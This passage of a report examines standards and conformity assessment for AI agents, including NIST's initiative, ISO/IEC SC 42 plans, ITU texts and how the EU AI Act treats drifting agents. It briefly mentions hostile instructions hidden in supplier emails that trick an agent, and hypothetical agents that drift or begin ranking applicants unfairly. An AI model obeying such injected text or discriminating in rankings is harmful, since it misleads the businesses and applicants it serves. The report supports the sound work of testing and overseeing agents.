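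The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already publishes a private standard, AIUC-1, for agents in business use. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, a supportive newsletter article, emphasises that outside assessors can test the standard's safeguards, which include preventing unauthorised actions and enforcing limits on access. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as foundations that AIUC-1 maps to and puts into practice. So even a standard written for agents relies on older documents for much of the general management work.

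New standards can age quickly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* warns that static or rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep pace, and asks for early guidance with frequent revisions. Standards can also affect competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and whichever design NIST chose would become the default for everyone else. Courts, insurers and government buyers might then use even a voluntary standard to judge reasonable care. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think capture by one firm is a major problem now, because the market is still fragmented.

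These risks favour narrow standards over a complete parallel set. An organisation can already assign responsibility for an agent under ISO/IEC 42001, and it can use a profile to check that it has considered tools and delegated tasks. But neither makes two suppliers' test results comparable. The case for new standards is strongest for common test methods and log formats, which are needed to compare results and logs across suppliers.

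### The comparison with functional safety

Industrial machines have acted without human review for decades, and engineers have standards for making them safe. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, engineers identify the hazards, define a safety function for each and decide how reliably it must work. A metal press, for example, must stop when a hand breaks a beam of light. The highest of the standard's four reliability levels requires a function in continuous use to have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

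Part of this method transfers well. The €5,000 limit in the ordering tool resembles the light beam because an assessor can test it separately from the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam found support for this approach among respondents such as Perplexity and CrowdStrike, which want at least one layer of fixed enforcement outside the model.

The comparison fails when the harm comes from the agent's judgement. A press can injure someone in a limited number of ways, and a sensor can detect a hand. The purchasing agent can waste money through a series of valid orders, each below €5,000, for hinges that don't quite fit, and no sensor can detect that it chose a poor supplier. Stopping the agent is not always safe either, because if it halts after cancelling an old order but before placing the new one, the factory is left without hinges.

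Reliability figures are also harder to establish for agents. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails from the records of many similar relays. An agent's failures depend on what it reads, and a dishonest supplier can write an email designed to make it fail, so a failure rate measured on ordinary emails would not be reliable. For conventional software, functional-safety standards rely on disciplined development, in which engineers trace the code back to written requirements, but nobody can trace a language model's billions of learned numbers back to requirements.

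Standards bodies are trying to extend the method to AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes a joint group, formed with the IEC's functional-safety committee, that is drafting a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. In September 2025 the group planned to hold ballots on the series within a year and publish it within three. None of its listed projects is specifically about agents.

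Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, which today's agents are not. The furniture maker could accept a less reliable agent, but it would still need an agreed way to count failures before it could compare purchasing agents.

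## What the standards committees have started and recommended

An agreed way to count an agent's failures would have to come from a standards body, or from a company whose method others copy. By December 2026, standards bodies had started several efforts on agents. ITU-T had approved at least one document, but most of the other work consisted of plans, consultations and proposals.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

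NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026 and runs it through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center works with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research. In its launch notice, NIST argued that agents can already work for hours at a time, but that their usefulness depends on how well they connect to outside systems and internal data. It expects "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" unless people can trust agents and connect them easily.

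The programme has three parts, which NIST calls pillars. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each:

1. Industry-led standards. NIST hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards. It then writes voluntary guidelines for industry to draw on when drafting standards. It also works with other US agencies to keep a leading role in international standards bodies.
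2. Open protocols. (A protocol is a set of rules by which programs exchange messages.) NIST identifies barriers that stop agents from working together, and the NSF pays for the development and security of open-source software through an existing grant programme.
3. Research. NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations to inform the design of protocols and help customers compare products.

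The programme's security evaluations come closest to what the furniture maker needs. If NIST published a test of how agents handle hidden instructions in emails, and two suppliers of purchasing agents both ran it, the furniture maker could compare the results. It would still have to decide what result was good enough, because NIST has promised evaluations and guidelines but has not mentioned a pass mark.

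NIST began with consultations. It asked for comments on agent security by 9 March 2026 and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. Organisations had until 20 March to register interest in listening sessions, which CAISI planned to hold from April. Each session was to cover barriers to AI adoption in one sector, with a focus on agents. The sessions involve no votes or binding decisions, so if a hospital asks for a standard log format, NIST may or may not act on the request.

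Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed the comments submitted to the security consultation. NIST also promised research, guidelines and "further deliverables" in the months after the launch but gave no titles or dates, so outsiders can't judge whether it is on schedule.

NIST also wants the initiative to support American leadership in international standards bodies, and speaks of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". In ISO, however, the United States has one vote, like every other participating country. A guideline that NIST writes with American companies can become an international standard only if enough other countries support it, and the language about dominance may make some of them less willing to do so.

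### SC 42's roadmap

SC 42's plans are in the business plan that ISO/IEC JTC 1 circulated on 22 September 2025, ahead of its November meeting in Chengdu. Every year SC 42's working groups list what they expect to do within 12 months, within 36 months and after five years or more. The lists contain the groups' own ideas, and each idea needs the usual ballot of member countries before it becomes a project.

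Two of the groups listed agents. Working Group 2, which deals with data, put "Data management for Agentic AI Context management" under its 12-month heading. The wording could mean one topic or two. An agent's context is everything the scaffold gives the model on a given call, such as instructions, earlier tool results and saved notes. By the third day of a hinge order, the purchasing agent's context might contain the manager's goal, three quotes and a complaint about one supplier's late delivery. If the scaffold drops the complaint to save space, the agent may order from the supplier that delivered late. The roadmap contains only the title, but a data standard could require a company to record where each item in the context came from and when the scaffold removed it.

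Working Group 4 covers use cases and applications. It has two existing projects on human-machine teaming, which is the division of a task between people and AI systems, and planned to propose more within 12 months. Its aim for the 36 months to September 2028 is to identify "potential projects" on teaming and AI agents. ISO allows 36 months for most new projects, so if the group identified a project at the end of that period and members then approved it, the standard would come out in late 2031.

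The other groups' lists address agents less directly. Working Group 1, which handles terminology, planned to keep monitoring concepts and has since begun the amendments on agentic terms. Working Group 5, on computational methods, lists a "potential AGI related topic" as five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. The joint group on testing places systems that keep learning after deployment in the same period, and none of its entries mentions agents.

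The roadmap is a fair guide to what a group will do once a project exists. For example, the functional-safety group has since taken all three parts of its TS 22440 series through the committee-draft stage, according to ISO. The roadmap is less reliable for subjects without a project, because a working group cannot decide on its own to start one.

Workshops carry even less weight. SC 42 regularly runs AI workshops that are open to people outside the committee. It uses what it hears there in its planning, along with contributions from national bodies and partner organisations and a collection of more than 185 use cases. A speaker's call for an agent standard can therefore lead to a project, but it is only an opinion until the members vote for one, even if the workshop was held under the ISO and IEC names. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 noted that it was unclear whether ISO, the IEC or both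 would produce the workshop series.

### New proposals in 2026

ISO publishes monthly lists of new work at ISO, the IEC and the ITU, which show the proposals that have reached a ballot. The lists for May (ISO, 2026), June and August 2026 had no proposals from SC 42. The July list had one, ISO/IEC 26741, on which voting closed on 16 July.

ISO/IEC 26741 would be a framework for describing an AI system as an object of conformity assessment. It comes from a joint group with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The title does not mention agents, but anyone assessing an agent needs to know whether "the system" includes the scaffold and the tools. The data group's 12-month topic on agentic AI was not among the proposals in any of the four months. A preliminary study would not appear in these lists, so the group may have been working on the subject without asking for a vote.

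Only one ISO proposal in those months named agents in this sense. It came from a different committee, ISO/TC 307, which works on blockchain and distributed ledgers (shared records that several organisations keep together so that none can quietly alter them). The proposal is titled "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", and its ballot opened on 7 August 2026 with a target date of 30 October. It is unclear from the title whether the framework would cover all AI agents or only software that acts on a ledger. If the project is approved, the standard would be due in late 2029 under the 36-month schedule ISO assigned to it.

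Several other committees proposed or began work that could affect agents without naming them:

| Committee's subject | Proposal | Latest step in the May to August lists |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural electronics | Safety of autonomous soil-working machinery | Voting closed 4 May |
| Software engineering | Capabilities of generative AI tools for software engineering | Voting closed 10 June |
| Health informatics | Personalised behaviour coach using generative AI | Ballot opened 19 June |
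| Cloud computing | Observability of cloud and distributed platforms | Approved as a project 26 June |
| Drones | Use of existing AI standards for drone safety, ethics and assurance | Approved as a project 11 August |
| Information security | Guidance on social-engineering threats | Voting closed 25 August |

The software-engineering proposal could well cover coding assistants. The cloud project deals with observability, the ability to work out what a system is doing from the data it produces, so it might help a company reconstruct an agent's actions. Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access or money, and a hidden instruction in a supplier's email tricks an agent in a similar way. The drone committee plans a report on applying existing AI standards.

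Work spread over so many committees needs coordination. Otherwise the cloud committee could define a log entry one way and SC 42 another, and a company that followed both standards would have to keep two sets of logs. JTC 1, the parent of both committees, coordinates those on information technology, but the committees for drones, health and farm machinery belong to other parts of ISO.

JTC 1 met in São Paulo from 4 to 8 May 2026. It gave an advisory group a wider mandate to coordinate standards for the metaverse (shared virtual worlds) and renewed a group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The account of the meeting mentions no equivalent group for agents. JTC 1 also agreed to survey its committees and the national bodies about future work from 29 June to 21 August (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). A national body could have suggested agents in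 the survey, but JTC 1 would then have to assign the subject to a committee before anyone started drafting.

### The ITU, IEEE and ETSI

On 29 August 2026, ITU-T approved a standard, which it calls a Recommendation, on how agents and systems from different suppliers can work together. Recommendation F.748.93, "Framework and Requirements for AI Agent Interoperability", came from Study Group 21, which covers multimedia. ISO records it as a new approved text, so it has a firmer status than anything specific to agents on SC 42's roadmap.

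The ITU used its faster approval procedure, in which a study group agrees that a draft is ready, members have four weeks to comment, and the ITU approves the text if nobody raises a substantial objection. For texts that affect policy or regulation, it keeps its traditional procedure, in which it formally consults governments. Its use of the faster procedure suggests that it regarded agent interoperability as a technical matter. That is reasonable for message formats but less reasonable for rules about what one company's agent may ask of another's.

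The record also lists the groups the drafters were to coordinate with. For F.748.93, these were two other ITU study groups. For a broader Recommendation on trust in networks that use AI, which ITU-T approved on 13 August, the groups also included SC 42 and the IEEE's AI standards committee. F.748.93, the text on agents, is meant to let different suppliers' products work together, but it had fewer formal ties to other standards bodies than the broader Recommendation did. Experts can still talk to each other without a formal link.

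A second ITU text is weaker because it sets no requirements that a manufacturer could conform to. On 21 May 2026, Study Group 20, which covers the Internet of Things, agreed a supplement on best practices for connecting with "agent-based things". According to ISO, the ITU handled it by "agreement", the procedure for non-normative material.

Study Group 17, which is responsible for security, contributed three new Recommendations at the end of August 2026. They concern authentication by telecom operators, cryptographic keys in shared cloud systems, and intrusion detection in vehicles. None is specifically about agents. The order in which standards are developed matters because a purchasing agent that can exchange messages with any supplier's agent can also receive hostile instructions from more places.

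The IEEE, an international association of engineers, has opened a project, P3394, on an interface through which language-model agents communicate with people and other programs. In 2025, ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, published TS 104 223, a technical specification with baseline security requirements for AI. It applies to AI models and systems in general, so a company could use it for an agent, but it was not written specifically for the agent loop.

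### Whether it is too early

Committees are slow, which is a good reason to start early. If SC 42 waited until 2028 for agent designs to settle and then took three years to write a standard, buyers would have no international standard until 2031, and suppliers will connect their products before then.

Suppose five companies sell purchasing agents and 40 hinge suppliers offer quotes online, each through its own interface. Connecting every agent to every supplier takes 200 adapters. With a common protocol, each of the 45 companies implements it once. The longer the market goes without one, the more adapters companies build and the more it costs them to switch. A large agent company may also prefer to keep its own interface, because a furniture maker that has connected to 40 suppliers through it will be reluctant to leave.

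Security is another reason, because attackers can already send agents hidden instructions, and a common test for these attacks would be useful even if it missed some. Private schemes such as AIUC-1 also fill the gaps that standards bodies leave, and the companies behind them don't have to follow ISO's rules on voting and comment.

One reason to wait is that developers are still trying out different kinds of agent, which is why Anthropic called the lack of a settled definition partly healthy. A standard can also make a mistake hard to correct. A committee might approve a format for agents' purchase orders that has no field for the person who authorised the order. If forty suppliers build their systems around it and everyone agrees two years later that the field is necessary, adding it will mean changing all forty systems at once or running two formats side by side. Wallsten and Oh Lam raised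 a similar worry about agent identity when they warned that whichever design NIST chose would become the default.

A premature standard may also fail. In the 1980s ISO developed a large family of network protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, and several governments told their departments to buy products that used it. Meanwhile, engineers had the simpler internet protocols working, and those won in the market. The committees' work took years and a great deal of expert time, though it did not lock anyone in.

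Expert time is scarce in AI standards too. In the year to September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 published 8 documents and added 17 projects, leaving 61 under way. At eight a year, it would need more than seven years to finish them. Output may rise, since many of these projects began at around the same time, but every new project on agents would need experts who are probably busy with others. SC 42 listed "call fatigue" among the problems of its growing programme. ISO and the IEC have since combined their procedural rules into a single edition, in force from 5 October 2026, which should make the rules easier to follow but does not increase the number of experts.

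In September 2025 CEN-CENELEC decided to postpone new AI work items outside the European Commission's mandate. The decision is weak evidence that standards for agents should wait. It applied to AI subjects of every kind and gave priority to the standards needed for the AI Act, so it reflects a shortage of time more than a judgement that agent designs are immature.

Some new AI work has entered Europe's programme despite the postponement. DIN's project to adopt the terminology amendment through JTC 21 began three months after the decision. But adopting a text that SC 42 is drafting takes much less work than writing a new one, and the amendment is to a vocabulary that other standards rely on. The project is therefore weak evidence that JTC 21 is now open to a European standard for agents. For now, a European company that wants a standard for agents has a better chance through its national body's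 seat in SC 42.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of document is clear. A test for hidden instructions or a format for logs does little harm if it is wrong, because a company can run a new test on the same agent next year. Committees can start on these now, preferably as technical specifications, which ISO reviews within three years, rather than the five it allows for a full standard. Protocols are riskier because thousands of other products come to depend on them.

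There is a middle course for protocols. JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit a specification that is already in use, and the national bodies then vote on it. The OpenDocument file format became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2006. Open-source programmers could likewise change an agent protocol as often as they needed to, with JTC 1 voting only once a stable version had many users. NIST's support for open protocols fits this approach well. The drawback is that the main design choices are made before the vote, mostly by the companies that could afford to take part from the beginning.

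### Who takes part

SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing countries in September 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier. Developing countries made up a third of the membership. More than 800 experts contribute, and around 250 people attend each plenary meeting, half of them online.

Leadership posts are less widely spread. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists 19 posts in SC 42 and its working groups. Nominees of the United States and Ireland hold four each, and Japan's hold three. South Africa has one, and no Latin American country has any. These figures do not prove that any country controls the results, because officers are supposed to run meetings impartially and national bodies do the voting. The figures also group officers by country, not employer. Employers may matter more for agent standards, because a company that sells agents can send experts to several national delegations.

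Consumer representatives are harder to find. In 2024, SC 42 named the involvement of consumer and societal groups as a challenge. A year later it reported progress, citing a project proposed by the OECD, a work plan with the World Economic Forum, and growth in the number of member countries. The OECD, the World Economic Forum and the member countries are not consumer organisations. SC 42 acknowledged that it could not solve the problem of widening participation once and for all.

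EU law recognises European organisations that represent some of the missing groups, namely consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. These organisations can take part in CEN-CENELEC's committees but have no vote. The ETUC represents workers under this arrangement. Its newsletter on SC 42's Sydney meeting relied on the meeting's documents, which shows how stretched such organisations can be even when they follow the subject closely.

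The European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, has also opened an inquiry into participation in AI standard-setting. The Ombudsman can question the Commission about how it requests standards and whether it checks that their drafting is balanced, but has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations. The Commission can influence them mainly through the terms of its requests and its funding. This leaves a gap in accountability, because harmonised standards have legal weight but the people who draft them answer to their committees and national bodies.

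NIST's consultations are easier to take part in, since anyone could comment on agent security without joining a committee or paying a fee. But commenting gives less influence than voting, because NIST alone decides what to do with the comments, whereas a national body that votes against an ISO draft can help to stop it. JTC 1's survey on future work was less open than NIST's consultations and went only to national bodies and JTC 1's own groups.

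The furniture maker could write to NIST about duplicate orders, which might take its purchasing manager an afternoon, or join a national committee, which would mean regular meetings for perhaps three years. The committee's subject is a small part of the manager's job, and the manager would sit alongside people whose employers pay them to attend. The hinge suppliers have even less reason to join. They did not buy the agent and may not know that one is writing to them, although they bear part of the cost when it orders the wrong goods and cancels.

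## What exactly is assessed when the system keeps changing

A furniture maker's AI purchasing agent may have the same name in June as in March but run on a newer model, with two extra tools and three months of saved notes. If a laboratory tested the agent in March, the furniture maker needs to know whether the test report still describes the agent it is using. Similarly, a complaint to NIST about duplicate orders would be useful only if it identified which version of the agent placed them.

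CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a European draft standard, defines the object of conformity assessment, the thing assessors examine, as an "entity to which specified requirements apply". Its examples include a product, a service, a person and any combination of these. An agent's limits are less obvious than those of a product such as a fire door, so before anyone can test an agent, someone has to draw a system boundary by deciding which parts belong to the system under assessment.

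### The parts that shape an agent's behaviour

Suppose the laboratory gave the purchasing agent 200 trial orders in March, and the agent got four wrong. Six parts of the agent contributed to that result, and changing any of them can change the error rate.

| Part | Who controls it | Example of a change | Effect on the March result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model company | A new version replaces the old one | The error rate no longer applies |
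| Instructions | The agent's supplier and the furniture maker | The manager adds "prefer local firms" | Tests of supplier choice need repeating |
| Tools | The agent's supplier and the firms that run the tools | The web search starts returning whole pages | Tests that used the search need repeating |
| Memory | The agent writes it, and the scaffold limits what it keeps | Three months of notes on suppliers | The result describes an agent with an empty memory |
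| Permissions | The furniture maker | The limit rises from €5,000 to €20,000 | The error rate may hold, but one error can cost four times as much |
| Surrounding software | The agent's supplier | The scaffold drops old messages sooner | Tests of long jobs need repeating |

No company controls all six parts. The agent's supplier cannot stop the model company from retiring a model, and perhaps neither will ever see the notes that build up at the furniture maker.

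Some test results remain valid when the system changes. If the laboratory confirmed that the ordering tool rejects any order above €5,000, that finding still holds after a model update. A test report therefore stays useful for longer if it separates results about fixed controls from results about the model's judgement.

Deciding what to include in an assessment is partly a commercial question. A supplier would like to certify the model, tools and surrounding software once and use the same certificate for every customer. But that leaves out the permissions and memory, which differ at each customer and affect how much harm the agent can do. If they were included, each installation would need its own assessment, which few small companies could pay for.

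Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent which delegates to three specialists could count as one AI system or four under EU law, depending on whether the specialists are on the market as separate products. If the furniture maker's supplier sold its three purchasing agents only as a set, one assessment could cover them all, but the quote-comparing agent might need its own if the supplier also sold it separately.

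### Drift, updates and a changed environment

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system acts, intended or not. A planned update is a change a company makes to the system on a known date. It may not cause drift, since a new model might choose the same hinge suppliers as the old one.

Drift can also occur without an update to the model, instructions or tools. Suppose the agent records every late delivery but never a punctual one. After a year its memory contains a complaint about nearly every regular supplier, so it starts to order from firms the company has never used.

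When only the environment changes, the agent behaves as before but gets different results. If the price of steel rises by 10%, the agent will spend more on hinges even though it compares quotes in the same way. A monthly spending report would look much the same if the agent had instead begun to choose more expensive suppliers.

The furniture maker can test whether the agent or its environment changed by giving the June agent the saved emails, quotes and web pages from March. If the June agent makes the same choices as the March agent did, the environment has probably changed. If it makes different choices, the company can clear the agent's memory and rerun the jobs, then restore the old model, until it finds the part responsible. This works only if someone kept copies of the old parts, including the model, which its provider may have withdrawn.

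Chance makes drift harder to recognise, because an agent can answer the same request differently on two runs. If the agent still gets 2% of orders wrong, a fresh set of 200 trial orders will contain seven or more errors about one time in nine. A rise from four errors in March to seven in June is therefore weak evidence of drift.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation unless it can replay the agent's choice of tools, memory updates and rules. They also cite a study by Rath, who found that drift in groups of language-model agents can be measured. But the drift did not grow steadily, so a company that checked such agents twice a year could miss a sudden change between checks.

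### How the EU AI Act treats a changing system

The EU AI Act has the most developed legal rules on when a changed AI system needs a new assessment. They apply to high-risk systems, and buying hinges is not a high-risk use. But suppose the furniture maker also licenses an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails them interview dates. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so this agent is high-risk even if it has the same model and scaffold as the purchasing agent.

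The company that develops the recruitment agent and sells it under its own name is the provider. The furniture maker, which uses the agent, is the deployer. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the agent, and for recruitment systems it can do so without an outside certifier.

That assessment depends on the agent's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Many agents have no narrow purpose, a problem the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses, or the intended purpose will include them. Excluding these uses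 in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent sorting job applications.

A provider can choose how to prove that it meets the Act's requirements, but following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which would have to show that the system does not comply. The Commission notes in its request to the standards bodies that the presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers. For example, a provider that follows a standard on data quality gains no presumption about accuracy.

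After the sale, a change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. For example, a change would qualify if the provider installed a model it had not planned for and the agent then ranked part-time applicants less accurately. Correcting a spelling mistake in the interview emails would not qualify.

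Whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. So does a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the furniture maker told its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the company would become the provider of a high-risk system, probably without realising it.

The Act also allows for changes determined in advance. When a system continues to learn after its sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The CEN-CENELEC draft suggests documenting the expected changes in performance, a way to identify each version, the test methods with numerical limits, and the combined effect of all the planned changes. The provider of the recruitment agent might declare that it will retrain the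 ranking model every quarter and release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the qualified applicants in a fixed set of 1,000 applications.

It is less clear how these rules apply to unplanned drift. The definition of substantial modification does not require a person to make the change, and under the CEN-CENELEC draft, providers are to review "unintended changes" that could amount to one. But the concept comes from older EU product law, and the Commission's non-binding guide to that law, the Blue Guide, has a three-part test for software. The change must alter the product's functions, type or performance in a way not anticipated in the first risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard or raise the risk, and someone must then supply the modified product or put it into service.

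Nannini and colleagues say this test suits a software patch, which arrives on a particular date. An agent that changes through its own notes may have no such date, and nobody supplies it a second time. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. Official guidance may reduce the mismatch. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, noted in June that the Commission's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

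### The standards JTC 21 is writing

By late 2026 JTC 21 had finished one of its harmonised standards for the AI Act. The table lists it with the main drafts.

| Document | Subject | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Published, and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft |
| prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Drafts |
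| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | Drafts |
| prEN 18285 | Framework for conformity assessment | Draft |

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the European Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the Act. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers an organisation's processes, so an audit against it would not show that the recruitment agent ranks applicants fairly. The Commission asked for a separate European standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

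CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would require providers to make each version of a system identifiable, and it recommends linking each one to the versions of its software and models. Providers would also have to control what their suppliers deliver and monitor the system until it is no longer in use. Their procedures would have to define, where applicable, which "time-based performance deviations and shifts" count as a breach of their quality objectives. That wording could cover gradual drift, but each provider would decide how large a shift is too large.

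The remaining standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To save time, they decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the public enquiry stage. They aimed to finish by the end of 2026, but that October every standard except EN 18286 was still in development.

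The drafts have also changed. In January 2026, the number prEN 18229-2 referred to a text on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July it referred to one on transparency. A supplier that promised in January to follow prEN 18229-2 would now have to explain which text it meant.

Most companies cannot follow the drafting closely, because working drafts are confidential until the public enquiry. After an inquiry, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

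The delay in the standards has already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

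The Commission originally proposed delaying the rules until standards and guidance were available. CERRE explains that Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. If the draft standards are delayed again, the provider of the recruitment agent will still have to comply in December 2027. It would have to prove compliance directly against the Act, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure.

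### Whether agents that drift can comply

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these rules and drafts to agents. It sorts agents into nine categories of use, such as recruitment and finance, and gives their providers a sequence of steps for compliance.

The paper's account of the drafts calls for some caution. Only the draft of EN 18286 was public when the paper appeared. For the others, Nannini and colleagues say they infer from the Act what any standard under it would have to address. For example, because the Act requires protection against misuse by outsiders, they infer that the cybersecurity standard must deal with an agent's access rights. But elsewhere they attribute specific content to that same confidential draft, such as an example of an email agent that should be allowed to read messages but not send or delete them. Outside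 readers could not check this, and the text may have changed since January.

On their reading, the standards depend on one another, so a provider that adopts only one will struggle. For instance, the quality management standard requires a provider to manage risk, but the method for doing so is in prEN 18228. They also find that the programme does not cover agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up across sessions, or tools that an agent discovers while working. Even a complete set of JTC 21 standards would therefore give no presumption of conformity for some of the main causes of drift.

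They advise providers to begin with an inventory of what the agent can do outside itself. It lists every external action, the data the agent can reach or create, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it could affect. The provider then asks four questions about each tool:

1. Does it process personal data?
2. Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart meter?
3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
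4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

Each "yes" points to another EU law. The recruitment agent's email tool processes names and work histories, so data protection law applies. The purchasing agent's mailbox contains suppliers' names and addresses, so the same law applies, even though this agent is not high-risk.

The inventory is useful beyond legal compliance because an assessor can compare it with the agent six months later. If the agent has a new tool, the boundary has moved. The inventory is less useful for detecting changes in the agent's judgement. The recruitment agent could begin to rank older applicants lower while using the same tools on the same data, and every entry in the inventory would still be correct.

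Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in behaviour. An agent that selects among documented tools or adapts within one session is not substantially modified if the provider foresaw and tested this. An agent that retrains itself on new data may be substantially modified if it does so without a plan that the provider assessed in advance. The hardest case is emergent drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or its memory gradually changes what it does.

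They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently be placed on the EU market. They argue that a provider must show that its system still behaves within the limits it assessed. If the provider cannot detect when the agent leaves those limits, it cannot meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness, logging, oversight and monitoring after sale.

They are wrong to call this the current legal position, because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply in April 2026 and still do not. Until December 2027, those requirements do not prevent a provider from selling the recruitment agent, although data protection and discrimination law already apply to its use.

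After that date the argument is sound, but it depends mostly on the drift being "untraceable". Whether drift is traceable depends largely on how the provider builds and monitors the agent. A recruitment agent with a fixed model, no memory between applicants and a record of every ranking has few ways to drift. Its provider could also check for drift by replaying last year's applications.

A provider could reply that the Act requires an acceptable level of risk, not that anyone detect every change. If the recruitment agent can only propose interview dates and cannot reject anyone, drift in its choice of dates can do little damage. This is a good answer for harms that a fixed control can prevent, but it does not work for the rankings. No limit on the agent's tools would reveal that it had started to rank women lower, so the provider would have to measure the results.

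Nannini and colleagues have a stronger case for groups of agents. They note that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together. If that is still true in December 2027, even a careful provider may be unable to show that a high-risk group of agents stays within its assessed limits. Providers of a single agent can use ordinary repeat tests, so the conclusion should not discourage them.

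### Four remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for the supplier to freeze the model, instructions, tools and surrounding software, and to clear the memory after each job. The March test report then remains valid for much longer. But the purchasing agent would lose its record of which vendors deliver late, and it would miss improvements and perhaps security fixes. The freeze also ends when the model company withdraws the model. Even a frozen agent reads new emails and web pages, so its results can still change.

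A supplier can instead declare a range of permitted change and test the whole range in advance, much as the AI Act allows for planned changes. This gives the supplier more freedom later but takes a lot of work at the start. Three models, four sets of tools and two states of memory make 24 combinations. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each of 200 trial orders, one combination takes 50 hours and all 24 take 1,200. Testing each part separately would take less time, but it would miss problems that arise only when, say, a new model is used with an old memory. If the range is very wide, the customer also learns little about the version it will receive.

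Reassessment on set triggers costs less. The furniture maker and its supplier could agree to repeat the tests after a new model, a new tool or a higher spending limit, or when a monthly check finds too many errors. The number of errors that should trigger a retest is hard to choose. With 200 trial orders a month and a true error rate of 2%, a trigger at seven errors would cause a false alarm about every nine months. A trigger at ten would cause one about every eleven years, but if the error rate doubled, the monthly check would miss it about seven times out of ten. Running more trial orders would reduce both false alarms and missed increases, but it would cost more.

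Continuous assessment compares samples of the agent's real work with the original results, so it can reveal drift between formal tests. Real work has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether each sampled order went to a sensible supplier, and that reviewer may need access to confidential emails or job applications. The agent's provider may also be unable to see its customers' systems. In that case, CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286 would have the provider include any necessary monitoring requirements in its instructions to the deployer. The furniture maker's own staff would then do part of the assurance work.

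Nannini and colleagues combine several of these remedies into what they regard as the minimum for high-risk agents. The provider saves regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and monitors its behaviour against the original assessment. If the behaviour drifts beyond a set threshold, the provider reassesses the agent and follows a written procedure to decide whether the change is a substantial modification. This is reasonable for the recruitment agent. For the agent that orders hinges, a fixed model and a few triggers for reassessment would probably be enough, since the ordering tool already limits the cost of a mistake.

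### Certification schemes and ISO/IEC 42007

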